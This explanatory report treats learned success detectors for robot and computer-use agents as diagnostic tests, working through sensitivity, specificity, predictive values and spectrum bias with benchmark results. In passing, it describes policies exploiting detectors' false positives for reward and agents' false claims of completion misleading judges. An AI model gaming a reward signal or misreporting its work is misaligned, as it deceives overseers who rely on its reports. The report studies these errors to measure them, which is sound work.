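# Evaluating learned success detectors as diagnostic tests

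## What is a success detector, and how is it like a diagnostic test?

A success detector is a learned model that takes a description of a task and a record of one attempt at it, and classifies the attempt as a success or a failure. The description is usually a sentence, such as an instruction to put a ring on a peg. The record is usually a video, or a few still images, from cameras around a robot. Many detectors today are vision-language models, which are neural networks that take images and text as input and produce text. Without a detector, a person has to watch the robot and note whether it completed the task.

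Like a success detector, a blood test uses limited evidence to give a positive or negative result about something it does not observe directly, and it is sometimes wrong. Clinical epidemiologists have worked out how to measure the errors of such tests and when measurements from one group of patients hold for another. Their measures apply to success detectors almost unchanged, as do several of their warnings.

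### Policies, rollouts and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing its next action from what it currently observes. One complete attempt at a task under that policy is a rollout (many papers call it an episode). The agent receives a reward, a number that scores what happened, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the goal as finding the policy π that maximizes

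$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

This is the expected sum of the rewards $r_t$ over the steps $t$, where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In robot manipulation, the robot often gets a reward only at the end, which is 1 if it did the task and 0 if it did not.

In a simulator, a short program can supply that number by reading off where every object is, but a real kitchen counter has no such readout. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists some workarounds from earlier research, such as tracking liquids with thermal cameras and reading the state of a door from accelerometers. Each new task needed its own equipment. People can score the rollouts instead, but this takes a lot of their time. According to *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues,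 2025), evaluating a single robot model, OpenVLA, took more than 2,500 rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour.

A learned detector removes most of that cost but gives some wrong verdicts. These errors matter in training because an algorithm rewarded by a detector increases the share of rollouts that the detector accepts. The share that actually succeed rises with it only to the extent that the verdicts are correct.

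### From recording to verdict

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a recent detector in enough detail to follow one verdict through. The input is the task instruction, ten frames spaced evenly through the main camera's video, and the final frame from any other camera, such as one on the robot's wrist. The prompt gives the frames in order and sets the standard: the robot must have completed the instruction by the end of the attempt. A dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished job counts as failure. The model writes no explanation. Chen takes the raw scores $z_1$ and $z_0$ that it gives to "true" and "false" as the answer and converts them into a probability of success:

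$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The offsets $b$ and the temperature $T$ (0.9 in the released version) are meant to correct the probabilities so they match observed frequencies. A threshold of 0.5 then turns the probability into a yes-or-no verdict. The whole calculation takes about a quarter of a second on one high-end processor.

Other detectors vary each of these parts. Zhou and colleagues use a single image and a plain question, such as "Is the drawer open? Answer yes or no". They fine-tune a small vision-language model for each scene on roughly 1,000 example images, which take less than ten minutes to collect. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate image classifier, with no text input, for each assembly job its robots learn, such as inserting a peg or a memory module. The robot gets a reward of 1 only when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85.

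Some models return a grade instead of a yes or no. Lee and colleagues' model gives a whole number from 1 (no progress towards the goal) to 5 (every requirement met). They chose grades because, in their simulated tasks, policies learned markedly worse from a learned binary verdict than from a learned progress score. A graded model can still be evaluated as a diagnostic test, because choosing a cut-off, such as counting only a 5 as success, turns its grades into binary results. Giving a 5 to a failed attempt is then the same mistake as answering "yes".

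### What the verdicts are for

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of 2,197 recorded robot attempts, lists four jobs that robotics researchers now give these models.

The first is reward. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks with their model as the only source of reward. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person supplied the rewards instead, the same procedure reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the differences between them are rough estimates.

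A detector can also filter training data. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) used one to select recorded demonstrations of a robot inserting and removing gears, then trained policies to imitate the demonstrations it accepted. The policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of 20 attempts, depending on the gear and whether the task was to insert or remove it.

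In policy evaluation, the detector replaces the human scorer. The system of Zhou and colleagues runs a policy, classifies the final image, uses a second learned policy to reset the scene, and repeats. It completes about 500 rollouts a day, during which a person intervenes about three times.

A success detector's remaining job is to trigger a retry while the robot is working. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, which describes a Google DeepMind model for planning robot tasks, Graesser and Xu (2026) write that success detection lets a robot choose between repeating a failed step and going on to the next.

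The effect of an error depends on the job. A false acceptance rewards a failure, adds a bad example to the training data, inflates a policy's score, or sends the robot to the next step before the current one is done. A false rejection withholds a deserved reward, discards a good example, lowers the score, or makes the robot repeat finished work. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that in all four jobs, researchers typically treat the verdict as true and seldom test the detector thoroughly before building it in.

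### From image classifiers to visual question answering

Learned success detectors are older than vision-language models. By 2019 several groups had trained image classifiers on pictures of finished and unfinished tasks and used the output as a reward. Singh and colleagues did this for draping cloth, shelving books and pushing mugs onto a coaster. They noted that a policy in training can reach situations unlike anything in the classifier's training data, and that some of these will get a high score by mistake. To correct these mistakes, they showed a person the situations with the highest scores and asked for the true label, 25 to 75 times in a training run. They picked high scores because a policy trained to maximize reward exploits false positives and gains nothing from false negatives.

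*MT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues, 2021) applied the method at a larger scale. Seven robots at Google collected data for twelve tasks, and one shared network used the final image of each rollout to assign a reward of 0 or 1 for each task. A rollout from one task could therefore serve as training data for a related one.

These classifiers could judge only the tasks in their training data. Du and colleagues at DeepMind instead treated success detection as visual question answering, an established task in which a model answers a written question about an image or video. Their questions followed a template, for example "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?", and the model, a version of DeepMind's Flamingo, answered yes or no. Human raters supplied the correct answers, by majority vote where they disagreed. The same method worked in a simulated house, on a real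 robot arm and, less well, on head-camera videos of people doing chores. When the researchers switched to a camera on the other side of the robot's workspace, the accuracy of the purpose-built classifiers fell by between 11 and 48 percentage points, while Flamingo's fell by less than 8.

Most later work keeps this form. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, tried it with an openly available model and found that a handful of recordings from the target setting could train an accurate detector, but detectors transferred poorly between environments. By July 2026, Google DeepMind had moved its detector from snapshots to continuous video to catch spills and slips partway through a task. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, still call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest challenges in robotics.

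Du and colleagues ended by cautioning that the field needs "thorough characterizations of the effects of false positives and false negatives" before anyone uses such a model as a reward. Diagnostic medicine has the vocabulary to describe these effects.

### The correspondence

| Medicine | Success detection |
|---|---|
| Patient | Rollout |
| Disease | True success |
| Diagnostic test | Success detector |
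| Prevalence of the disease | The policy's true success rate |
| Reference standard (such as a biopsy) | Human label or simulator's state check |

In this report, a positive case is a rollout in which the robot did the task, and a positive verdict is one that accepts the rollout. This differs from medicine, where a positive result is usually bad news. Some roboticists call the same models failure detectors and may count a failure as the positive case, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one follows.

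The last row of the table reflects a distinction that Barton, Ethier and colleagues (2017) draw in *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* among the disease, the test under study, and the reference test that researchers use to decide who has the disease. The reference test is only the best available evidence and can be wrong. The same is true of human labels of rollouts. In the simulated house of Du and colleagues, raters disagreed often enough that human-level balanced accuracy (defined below; a perfect score is 100%) was only about 88%.

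### The two-by-two table

Every accuracy measure is computed from a set of rollouts whose verdict and true outcome are both known. Each rollout falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly succeeded | Truly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Detector rejects | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one column. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the detector accepts, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of true failures that it rejects, TN / (TN + FP). The false-positive rate is the share of true failures that it accepts, FP / (TN + FP), which equals one minus specificity.

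The predictive values are calculated from the rows. The positive predictive value is the share of accepted rollouts that are true successes, TP / (TP + FP). The negative predictive value is the share of rejected rollouts that are true failures, TN / (TN + FN). A user of the detector needs these values because the user sees the verdict and wants to know whether the rollout actually succeeded. Prevalence is the share of all rollouts in the success column.

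Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can mislead. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, a detector that rejects everything is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so the same detector scores 0.5, as a coin toss would. Balanced accuracy is the usual headline figure for success detectors, and the best of the thirteen models that Navasardyan and colleagues tested averaged 0.77. Youden's J, a statistic from 1950, puts the same information on another scale. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. A balanced accuracy of 0.77 is therefore a J of 0.54.

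Neither summary shows which kind of error a test tends to make. In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) compare a test with 98% sensitivity and 80% specificity to one with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity. J is 0.78 for both. If half the cases are truly positive, a positive result is right 83% of the time with the first test and 98% of the time with the second, so someone filtering training data would much prefer the second.

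A detector that returns a score has a different sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off, and raising one usually lowers the other. In *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) give the example of a blood-based measure for prostate cancer, which had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 3% at a cut-off of 0.05, but a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 57% at 0.15. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. This makes it useful for comparing models, but it does not give the error rates at the single cut-off a detector uses in practice.

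### Ninety per cent, twice

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and a policy at the start of training succeeds in 5% of its rollouts. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 50 are successes, and the detector accepts 45 of them. The other 950 are failures, and it wrongly accepts 10% of them, or 95. Of the 140 rollouts it accepts, 45 are successes. The positive predictive value is therefore 32%, and about two thirds of the rewards go to failures.

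If the policy then improves until it succeeds 80% of the time, while the detector's error rates stay the same, the detector accepts 720 of the 800 successes and 20 of the 200 failures, so its positive predictive value is 97%.

| True success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99% |
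| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% | 97% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 720 | 20 | 97% | 69% |

The general formula, with prevalence $p$, is

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

A positive verdict multiplies the odds of success by the detector's sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which epidemiologists call the positive likelihood ratio. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, this ratio is 9. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, the odds that an attempt succeeded are 1 to 19 before the verdict and 9 to 19 after a positive one, which is still less than even.

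This situation also arises in screening for rare diseases. Silveira and colleagues give the example of an HIV blood test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, only about 14% of those who test positive are infected, because false positives among the many uninfected people outnumber the infections. Among intravenous drug users in Brazil, where prevalence is 23.1%, the same test has a positive predictive value of 95%.

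Early training is like screening the general population. True successes are so rare that even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. The example's 5% success rate is realistic, since the policies that Lee and colleagues set out to improve began at 5% and 10%. At a 5% success rate, higher specificity can improve the positive predictive value much more than higher sensitivity can. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts the positive predictive value only from 32% to 34%. Reaching a positive predictive value of 90% through specificity alone would require raising specificity from 90% to about 99.5%.

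Late in training, the detector's rejections become less reliable than its acceptances. At an 80% success rate, 80 of the 260 rejected rollouts were successes, so if a robot tried again after every rejection, nearly a third of its retries would repeat a finished task. Using the detector to score the policy would also overestimate a low success rate and underestimate a high one, giving 14% when the true rate is 5% and 74% when it is 80%.

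### The assumption in the arithmetic

The example held sensitivity and specificity at 90% while the success rate rose from 5% to 80%. Medical teaching often treats them as constant too. Monaghan and colleagues tell students to treat both as "inherently stable" properties of a test, and mention the exceptions only in a parenthesis. Silveira and colleagues simulated 500,000 two-by-two tables in which prevalence had no effect on either. But they generated the sensitivities and specificities from preset values of J and assigned prevalence at random. They therefore built the independence into the simulation, so the result isn't evidence for it.

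Barton and colleagues trace the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay constant to Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted's founding article on probabilistic reasoning in medicine, and call it false. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, agree that the conditions for it are rarely met. Sensitivity is an average over all the successes and specificity an average over all the failures, and some cases are harder to judge than others. These averages are sure to stay constant only if the mix of easy and hard cases stays the same within each group.

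A success detector's specificity may change as the policy it judges improves. An untrained policy may fail by never touching the peg, while a half-trained one may leave it a millimetre short of the hole. If the second kind of failure is harder to see, a specificity of 90% measured on the first kind is a poor guide to how the detector will do later in training. The 97% in the example assumes that specificity is still 90% after training has raised the policy's success rate to 80%.

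## How accurate are current success detectors?

The worked example assumed a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Some real detectors do about that well on some recordings but can be close to guessing on others. Robotics researchers mostly publish balanced accuracy or AUROC, which leaves the two error rates unknown. Researchers who study software agents more often report the two rates separately.

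### Thirteen detectors on fourteen sources

Navasardyan and colleagues released FailBench in September 2026. They knew of no earlier evaluation that had scored a detector on several independently collected sources under one protocol. FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and 2 with simulated ones. By each source's own labels, 1,021 attempts succeeded and 1,176 failed. Thirteen models judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Six were general-purpose vision-language models, two were trained for robot work in general, and five were purpose-built failure detectors.

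Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mean balanced accuracy, 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open-weight model also from Google, averaged 0.75. These means give every source equal weight. Pooling all the attempts instead puts Gemma ahead, 0.76 to 0.74. The weakest detector scored 0.50.

| Source | What the robot does | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it | Mean of all 13 |
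|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFAC | Six tasks, with deliberate mistakes | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| PhAIL | Moves items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| UR5-Fail | Picks, places and pushes objects | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| ArmnetBench | Stacks, inserts, clips and folds | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| RH20T | Many everyday manipulation skills | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| REASSEMBLE | Assembles parts on a task board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

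Gemini leads Gemma by 22 points on PhAIL but trails it by 11 on RH20T, so the overall ranking is little help in choosing a detector for a new robot. PhAIL contributed only 13 successes, so a single verdict on one of them moves a detector's PhAIL score by almost 4 points.

REASSEMBLE, which covers contact-rich assembly, was the hardest real-robot source. No model scored above 0.60 on it in the main comparison. With 64 failures and 60 successes, that score has a margin of error of about ±0.09, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Gemma reached 0.61 in a later run, and 0.65 when the researchers blacked out everything except the part of the image that shows the outcome.

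That blackout was a variant of cropping, the one remedy that helped noticeably. In a shot of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is seated. Navasardyan and colleagues had one model, which didn't know the outcome, draw a box around the region that mattered, and then gave the detector only the cropped image. When Gemini did both jobs, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. A majority vote of the three best detectors improved accuracy about as much, at roughly three times the cost.

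### Which findings are measurements?

The scores above are measurements. Two explanations that accompany them in the abstract of FailBench have weaker support.

Detectors may do well when the outcome is visible in how objects move, and badly when it depends on physical contact. The assembly scores fit this pattern, but Navasardyan and colleagues did not label the attempts by the kind of evidence needed to judge them. They call the distinction "a reading of the samples we examined".

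Detectors also lean towards "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. The researchers base this on reading recordings and written reasoning, mostly Gemma's, without a fixed protocol. In one case, a bunch of grapes appears to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras show it still on the table. Gemma had all three views and answered "success". In another, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning describes the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. The researchers state that nothing in this part of their analysis has statistical support. The reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers (1,868 characters) than for right ones (1,464), so too little reasoning on hard cases doesn't explain the errors.

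REFLECT provides a limited check on the lean toward answering "success". It contains 30 scripted kitchen attempts, all failures, so the share that a detector rejects is its specificity on them. Gemini rejected 40% in the main comparison and 57% in a later run, while Gemma rejected 73% and then 63%. These figures are low, but 30 failures from one kitchen can't establish a general bias, and without successes we can't tell whether the same detectors had high sensitivity. Two of the purpose-built detectors, RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, lean the other way and answered "failure" to nearly everything.

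### Purpose-built detectors

Each of the five purpose-built detectors is a general model trained further on robot data. Navasardyan and colleagues ran the original models with the same prompts and inputs, and every detector had a lower average than the model it was built from. The gap was 0.3 points or less for Guardian and FailSense-Calvin-3B, which is effectively a tie. The others trailed by more: 4 points for RoboFAC-7B, 6 for RoboReward-8B and 9 for ViFailback-8B.

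Guardian tied with the original model overall because its extra training helped a great deal on familiar data and did some harm elsewhere. On the two sources that its own developers had released, Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, while the original model scored 0.58 and 0.56. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.60 and the original 0.64.

### How RoboFAC-7B scored 81%

RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on their real-robot test set. FailBench reported a balanced accuracy of 0.53 on a sample of attempts from the same set, and both figures are correct.

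FailBench drew 30 successes and 30 failures from the set. RoboFAC-7B accepted 2 of the successes and none of the failures, which gives a sensitivity of 6.7% and a specificity of 100%. The developers' full set has 960 failures and 244 successes, so about 80% of it is failures. Navasardyan and colleagues applied the two measured rates to that mix:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{960 \times \frac{30}{30} + 244 \times \frac{2}{30}}{1204} = \frac{960 + 16.3}{1204} = 0.811$$

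This is within half a point of the published figure. A detector that rejected every attempt without watching the video would score 960/1204, or 79.7%. RoboFAC-7B, which does use the video, scores little more than one point higher.

When failures make up 80% of a test set, plain accuracy gives specificity four times the weight of sensitivity. Plain accuracy is therefore best compared with the share of the larger class. For example, ViFailback reports 90.0% accuracy for its general-purpose base model on a test set with 445 failures out of 500, where labelling every attempt a failure would score 89.0%.

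Used as a reward, RoboFAC-7B would give no credit for 28 of 30 successes. Its perfect specificity is also uncertain, because accepting none of 30 failures is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 10%, at which it would accept failures more often than successes.

### Two high scores from single sources

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, report an AUROC of 0.965 without training a detector. They show a vision-language model the video and a statement that the robot completes the task, then measure the probability the model assigns to "True" as the next word. They detect success by combining the rise in this probability over the video with the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole recording. The test set was 279 attempts by one family of low-cost arms, 150 of them successful.

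Because this figure is an AUROC, it does not show how many failures the detector would accept in use. A high AUROC on one test set also does not guarantee a high one on another. Robometer-4B, a trained reward model that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, had an AUROC of 0.930 on their 279 attempts. RoboJev, by a different Chen, reports an AUROC of 0.777 for Robometer-4B on 268 other attempts by arms of the same family. The studies fed it video differently, which may account for part of the drop. It ranked 459 attempts by various robots better, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.7% to 59.8% because the usual cut-off of 0.5 suited those attempts less well.

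RoboJev's headline figure is a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on the same 268 attempts, all by SO-101 arms. Its training data included other recordings of these arms, some from the same physical set-up. It scored 92.5% on the 80 SO-101 test attempts whose task was new to it, and 78.2% on the 459 attempts from combinations of laboratory and robot absent from its robot training. Given the same images, the model Chen built it from scored 88.1% on the SO-101 attempts and 79.4% on the 459 unfamiliar ones. As with Guardian, the training improved accuracy on familiar data but not elsewhere. Chen also examined the test sets while developing the model, which tends to inflate the results.

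RoboJev scored 93.3% on a further 135 videos contributed by hobbyists and other users. The original sample had 200 videos, but in 65 of them the labeller could not tell whether the robot had succeeded. Chen left those out of the score, although a detector in use has to judge such videos too.

Chen does not report RoboJev's sensitivity and specificity separately. Its balanced accuracy of 95.2% means that they add up to 190.4%, so specificity could be anywhere from 90.4% to 100%. For a policy that succeeds 5% of the time early in training, the positive predictive value could then be anywhere from 35% to 100%, so we can't tell from the balanced accuracy whether most of the rewards would go to failures.

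### Newer frontier models on robot video

FailBench tested no Claude model and no OpenAI model later than GPT-4o. Chen ran four recent models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) on four frames from each attempt. With no special training on robots, the models reached a balanced accuracy of 92% to 93% on the SO-101 attempts and 74% to 79% on the unfamiliar laboratories and robots.

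The evidence for a general jump in accuracy is weak. The SO-101 attempts come from ArmnetBench, which FailBench also drew on, and the best score on that part of FailBench was 0.78. Newer models may explain the improvement, but the attempts also differ. FailBench used only the rollouts of ArmnetBench's most successful policy, whose failures may be harder to spot. The unfamiliar attempts come from a collection that FailBench also sampled, and Gemini 3 Flash had already scored 0.83 on a selection of 120 attempts from it.

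In November, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested how well 27 models rank attempts at tasks, using 1,117 videos of real robots (*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, 2026). Among attempts at the same task, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while a random choice would pick it less than half the time.

Liang and colleagues also collected failures that resemble successes, such as a robot wiping with an empty gripper or putting an object in the wrong place. They then counted how many of these scored at least as high as the median completed attempt, which gives a false-positive rate at a cut-off that accepts half of the successes. Few failures passed under GPT-6.1 Sol, but half or more passed under TOPReward, which is no better than guessing. Because they used TOPReward's basic score and a smaller underlying model,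 this doesn't refute the 0.965, but it does show that the figure is a poor guide to performance on harder failures.

More than a third of the single-camera views in the collection showed too little to judge the task fully, and none of the models tested had a way to report this.

### Detectors for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates websites and desktop programs by clicking and typing. Each attempt is recorded as a series of screenshots and a log of actions, often with the agent's written reasoning. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared their own detector, the Universal Verifier, with two established ones on two sets of web tasks with human labels. The percentages below are calculated from the false-positive and false-negative rates they report.

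| Detector | Underlying model | Sensitivity (140 runs) | Specificity (140 runs) | Sensitivity (106 runs) | Specificity (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 76% | 55% | 88% | 40% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 90% | 82% | 72% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 78% | 88% | 60% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 93% | 71% | 74% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 99% | 69% | 92% |

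Switching to a stronger underlying model made WebVoyager and WebJudge accept fewer failures but reject more successes. For WebJudge, the loss in sensitivity was larger than the gain in specificity, so Youden's J fell from 0.45 to 0.36 on the 140 runs and from 0.48 to 0.45 on the 106 runs.

The Universal Verifier writes its success criteria before it has access to the run, then selects the screenshots most relevant to each criterion. It rejects nearly a third of true successes, but it accepts so few failures that its positive verdicts are much more reliable. At the rates measured on the 140 runs, its positive predictive value for an agent that succeeds 5% of the time is 78%, compared with 8% for WebVoyager with GPT-4o. Rosset and colleagues refined their design using those 140 runs, so the 106 runs are the fairer test.

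*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, measured the bias towards reporting success that Navasardyan and colleagues could only describe from samples. It used human labels for 1,019 runs on websites, phones and desktop computers, rather than the scripted checks common in this field. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found such checks wrong in 15.3% of 150 recorded failures. *OSReward* then tested 27 models as judges on all the runs and on a subset of 284 hard ones. The human labellers had disagreed on most of the hard runs.

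| Judge | Sensitivity, all runs | Specificity, all runs | Sensitivity, hard runs | Specificity, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 89% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 88% | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 43% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 80% | 86% | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100% | 46% | 99% | 2% |

Most of the 27 judges had higher sensitivity than specificity, including Gemini 3 Flash, the leader on FailBench. Across all judges, false acceptances outnumbered false rejections by three to one. Claude Opus 4.8 had a plain accuracy of 69.7% on the hard runs. About 70% of those runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would be about as accurate.

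Judges seem to lean towards success because of the agent's text. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges received changed accuracy by less than half a point. An agent's false claim that it has finished can therefore mislead a judge even when the screenshots show otherwise. Robot videos contain no such claim, so any lean towards success there must have a different cause.

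A detector for software tasks can also inspect the application itself, as the one in *VeriCUA* (2026) does. On desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, it had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 86%, compared with 75% and 72% for a vision-language model that only judged the record. On Android phone tasks, it beat the model on both sensitivity (88% to 70%) and specificity (92% to 85%). The detector declined to judge about a fifth of the runs, which these figures count as rejections.

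A detector with an adjustable cut-off can be compared with others at the same false-positive rate. On one web benchmark, *SeekJudge* (2026) set its detector's cut-off to match a rival's false-positive rate, and the detector accepted 70% of successes compared with the rival's 54%. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.94 across three benchmarks.

Some published error rates are predictive values. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), human annotators checked 480 runs that an automated judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. They found that 475 of the accepted runs and 25 of the rejected runs (5.2%) had succeeded. The paper reports the 5.2% as a false-negative rate, but a false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that the judge rejects. Calculating it requires knowing how often the judge accepts a run. These counts imply a false-negative rate of 5% (95% sensitivity) if the judge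 accepts half of all runs, and 32% (68% sensitivity) if it accepts one in ten.

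## What is spectrum bias, and how does it enter detector benchmarks?

On FailBench, the detector Gemma-4-31B-it had a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on one source of robot recordings and 0.58 on another. The sources differ in their robots, cameras and tasks, but also in the kinds of failure they contain, and some failures are much easier to spot than others. Medical researchers described this problem in the 1970s, after several promising diagnostic tests had disappointed doctors.

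One of these was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that many bowel cancers release. The test looked good when researchers compared people with advanced cancer to healthy people. But it did poorly at the two harder tasks doctors needed it for: finding early tumours, which often release little of the protein, and telling cancer from other bowel diseases, some of which also raise its level.

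Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed evaluations of diagnostic tests and found two main faults. Some studies covered too narrow a range of people with the disease, or of people without it, which made sensitivity and specificity look too high. In others, researchers had not kept the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis used to check it.

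### Why cases near the cut-off cause most of the errors

Many diseases are a matter of degree. Usher-Smith and colleagues use the example of diabetes, with a cut-off at a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L. Laboratory measurements of glucose have some error, so someone whose true level is 7.1 could easily get a reading below 7, while someone whose true level is 12 almost never will. The test's overall error rate therefore depends on how many of the people tested are close to the cut-off.

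The same holds for a robot inserting a peg. Suppose the task counts as done when the peg is at least 10 mm into the hole. A detector in effect estimates the depth from video, with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 2 mm), and accepts the attempt if its estimate is at least 10 mm.

| True depth | True outcome | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | Failure | Almost 0% |
| 8 mm | Failure | 16% |
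| 9.5 mm | Failure | 40% |
| 10.5 mm | Success | 40% |
| 14 mm | Success | 2% |

This detector would look perfect on failures if the policy never got the peg near the hole, but barely useful if the policy usually stopped half a millimetre short.

Some errors do not depend on how severe the disease or failure is. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that few markers are specific to one disease. B-type natriuretic peptide, a hormone doctors measure to help diagnose heart failure, also rises in kidney failure. The robot equivalent is a failure that shares the visible signs of success, such as an arm that makes wiping motions over a table with nothing in its gripper.

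### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

A spectrum effect is a difference in a test's accuracy between subgroups of cases. Spectrum bias is an error in an accuracy estimate that arises when the mix of cases in a study differs from the mix in actual use. A test can have a large spectrum effect without bias if the study's mix matches the intended use. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because this variation is inherent in tests and not always a fault in a study.

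A study of the cervical smear test shows the difference. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analysed data from 1,781 French women who had a smear and then an examination of the cervix, with a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Some came for routine screening, and the others came to a referral clinic because an earlier smear had been abnormal.

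| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence of disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |

Both columns are accurate for the women they describe, so the difference between them is a spectrum effect. It would become a bias if the clinic relied on the screening figures. At the clinic's prevalence, those figures imply that 95% of positive smears are correct, but the clinic's own figures give 79%.

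Part of the difference arose because the people reading the smears knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the same slides without that information and settled their disagreements, specificity was 92% in screening and 77% in the clinic, a gap of 15 points rather than 34.

Elie and Coste use the words differently, speaking of bias only when a subgroup difference also changes the likelihood ratios, and so the probability of disease after a test result. In the routine readings, for example, age affected sensitivity and specificity but not the likelihood ratios once they had allowed for other factors, so they call age a source of spectrum effect only. When judging a benchmark, it is more useful to ask whether its error rates hold for the policy that someone plans to train or evaluate.

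### How much the mix matters in medicine

Usher-Smith and colleagues used simulations to see how large the effect could get. They gave each simulated person a true value of some trait, defined disease as a value of 7 or more, and let the test measure the trait with error. First they moved the whole population up or down the scale. As the disease became rarer, specificity rose and sensitivity fell, each by up to about 30 percentage points, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

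They then simulated two well-separated groups, as in a study that takes its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the community. This is a case-control design, in which researchers select people based on their known disease status. With 20% of people diseased in both simulations, sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99% in the separated groups, compared with 85% and 95% in the single population. The test did better in the separated groups because fewer people were close to the cut-off.

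Such a difference could change a doctor's decision. In a hypothetical example from the same article, a case-control study gives a test for bacterial infection a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each, and a study in the general population gives 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, 78% of positive results would be correct under the first pair of figures, but only 50% under the second.

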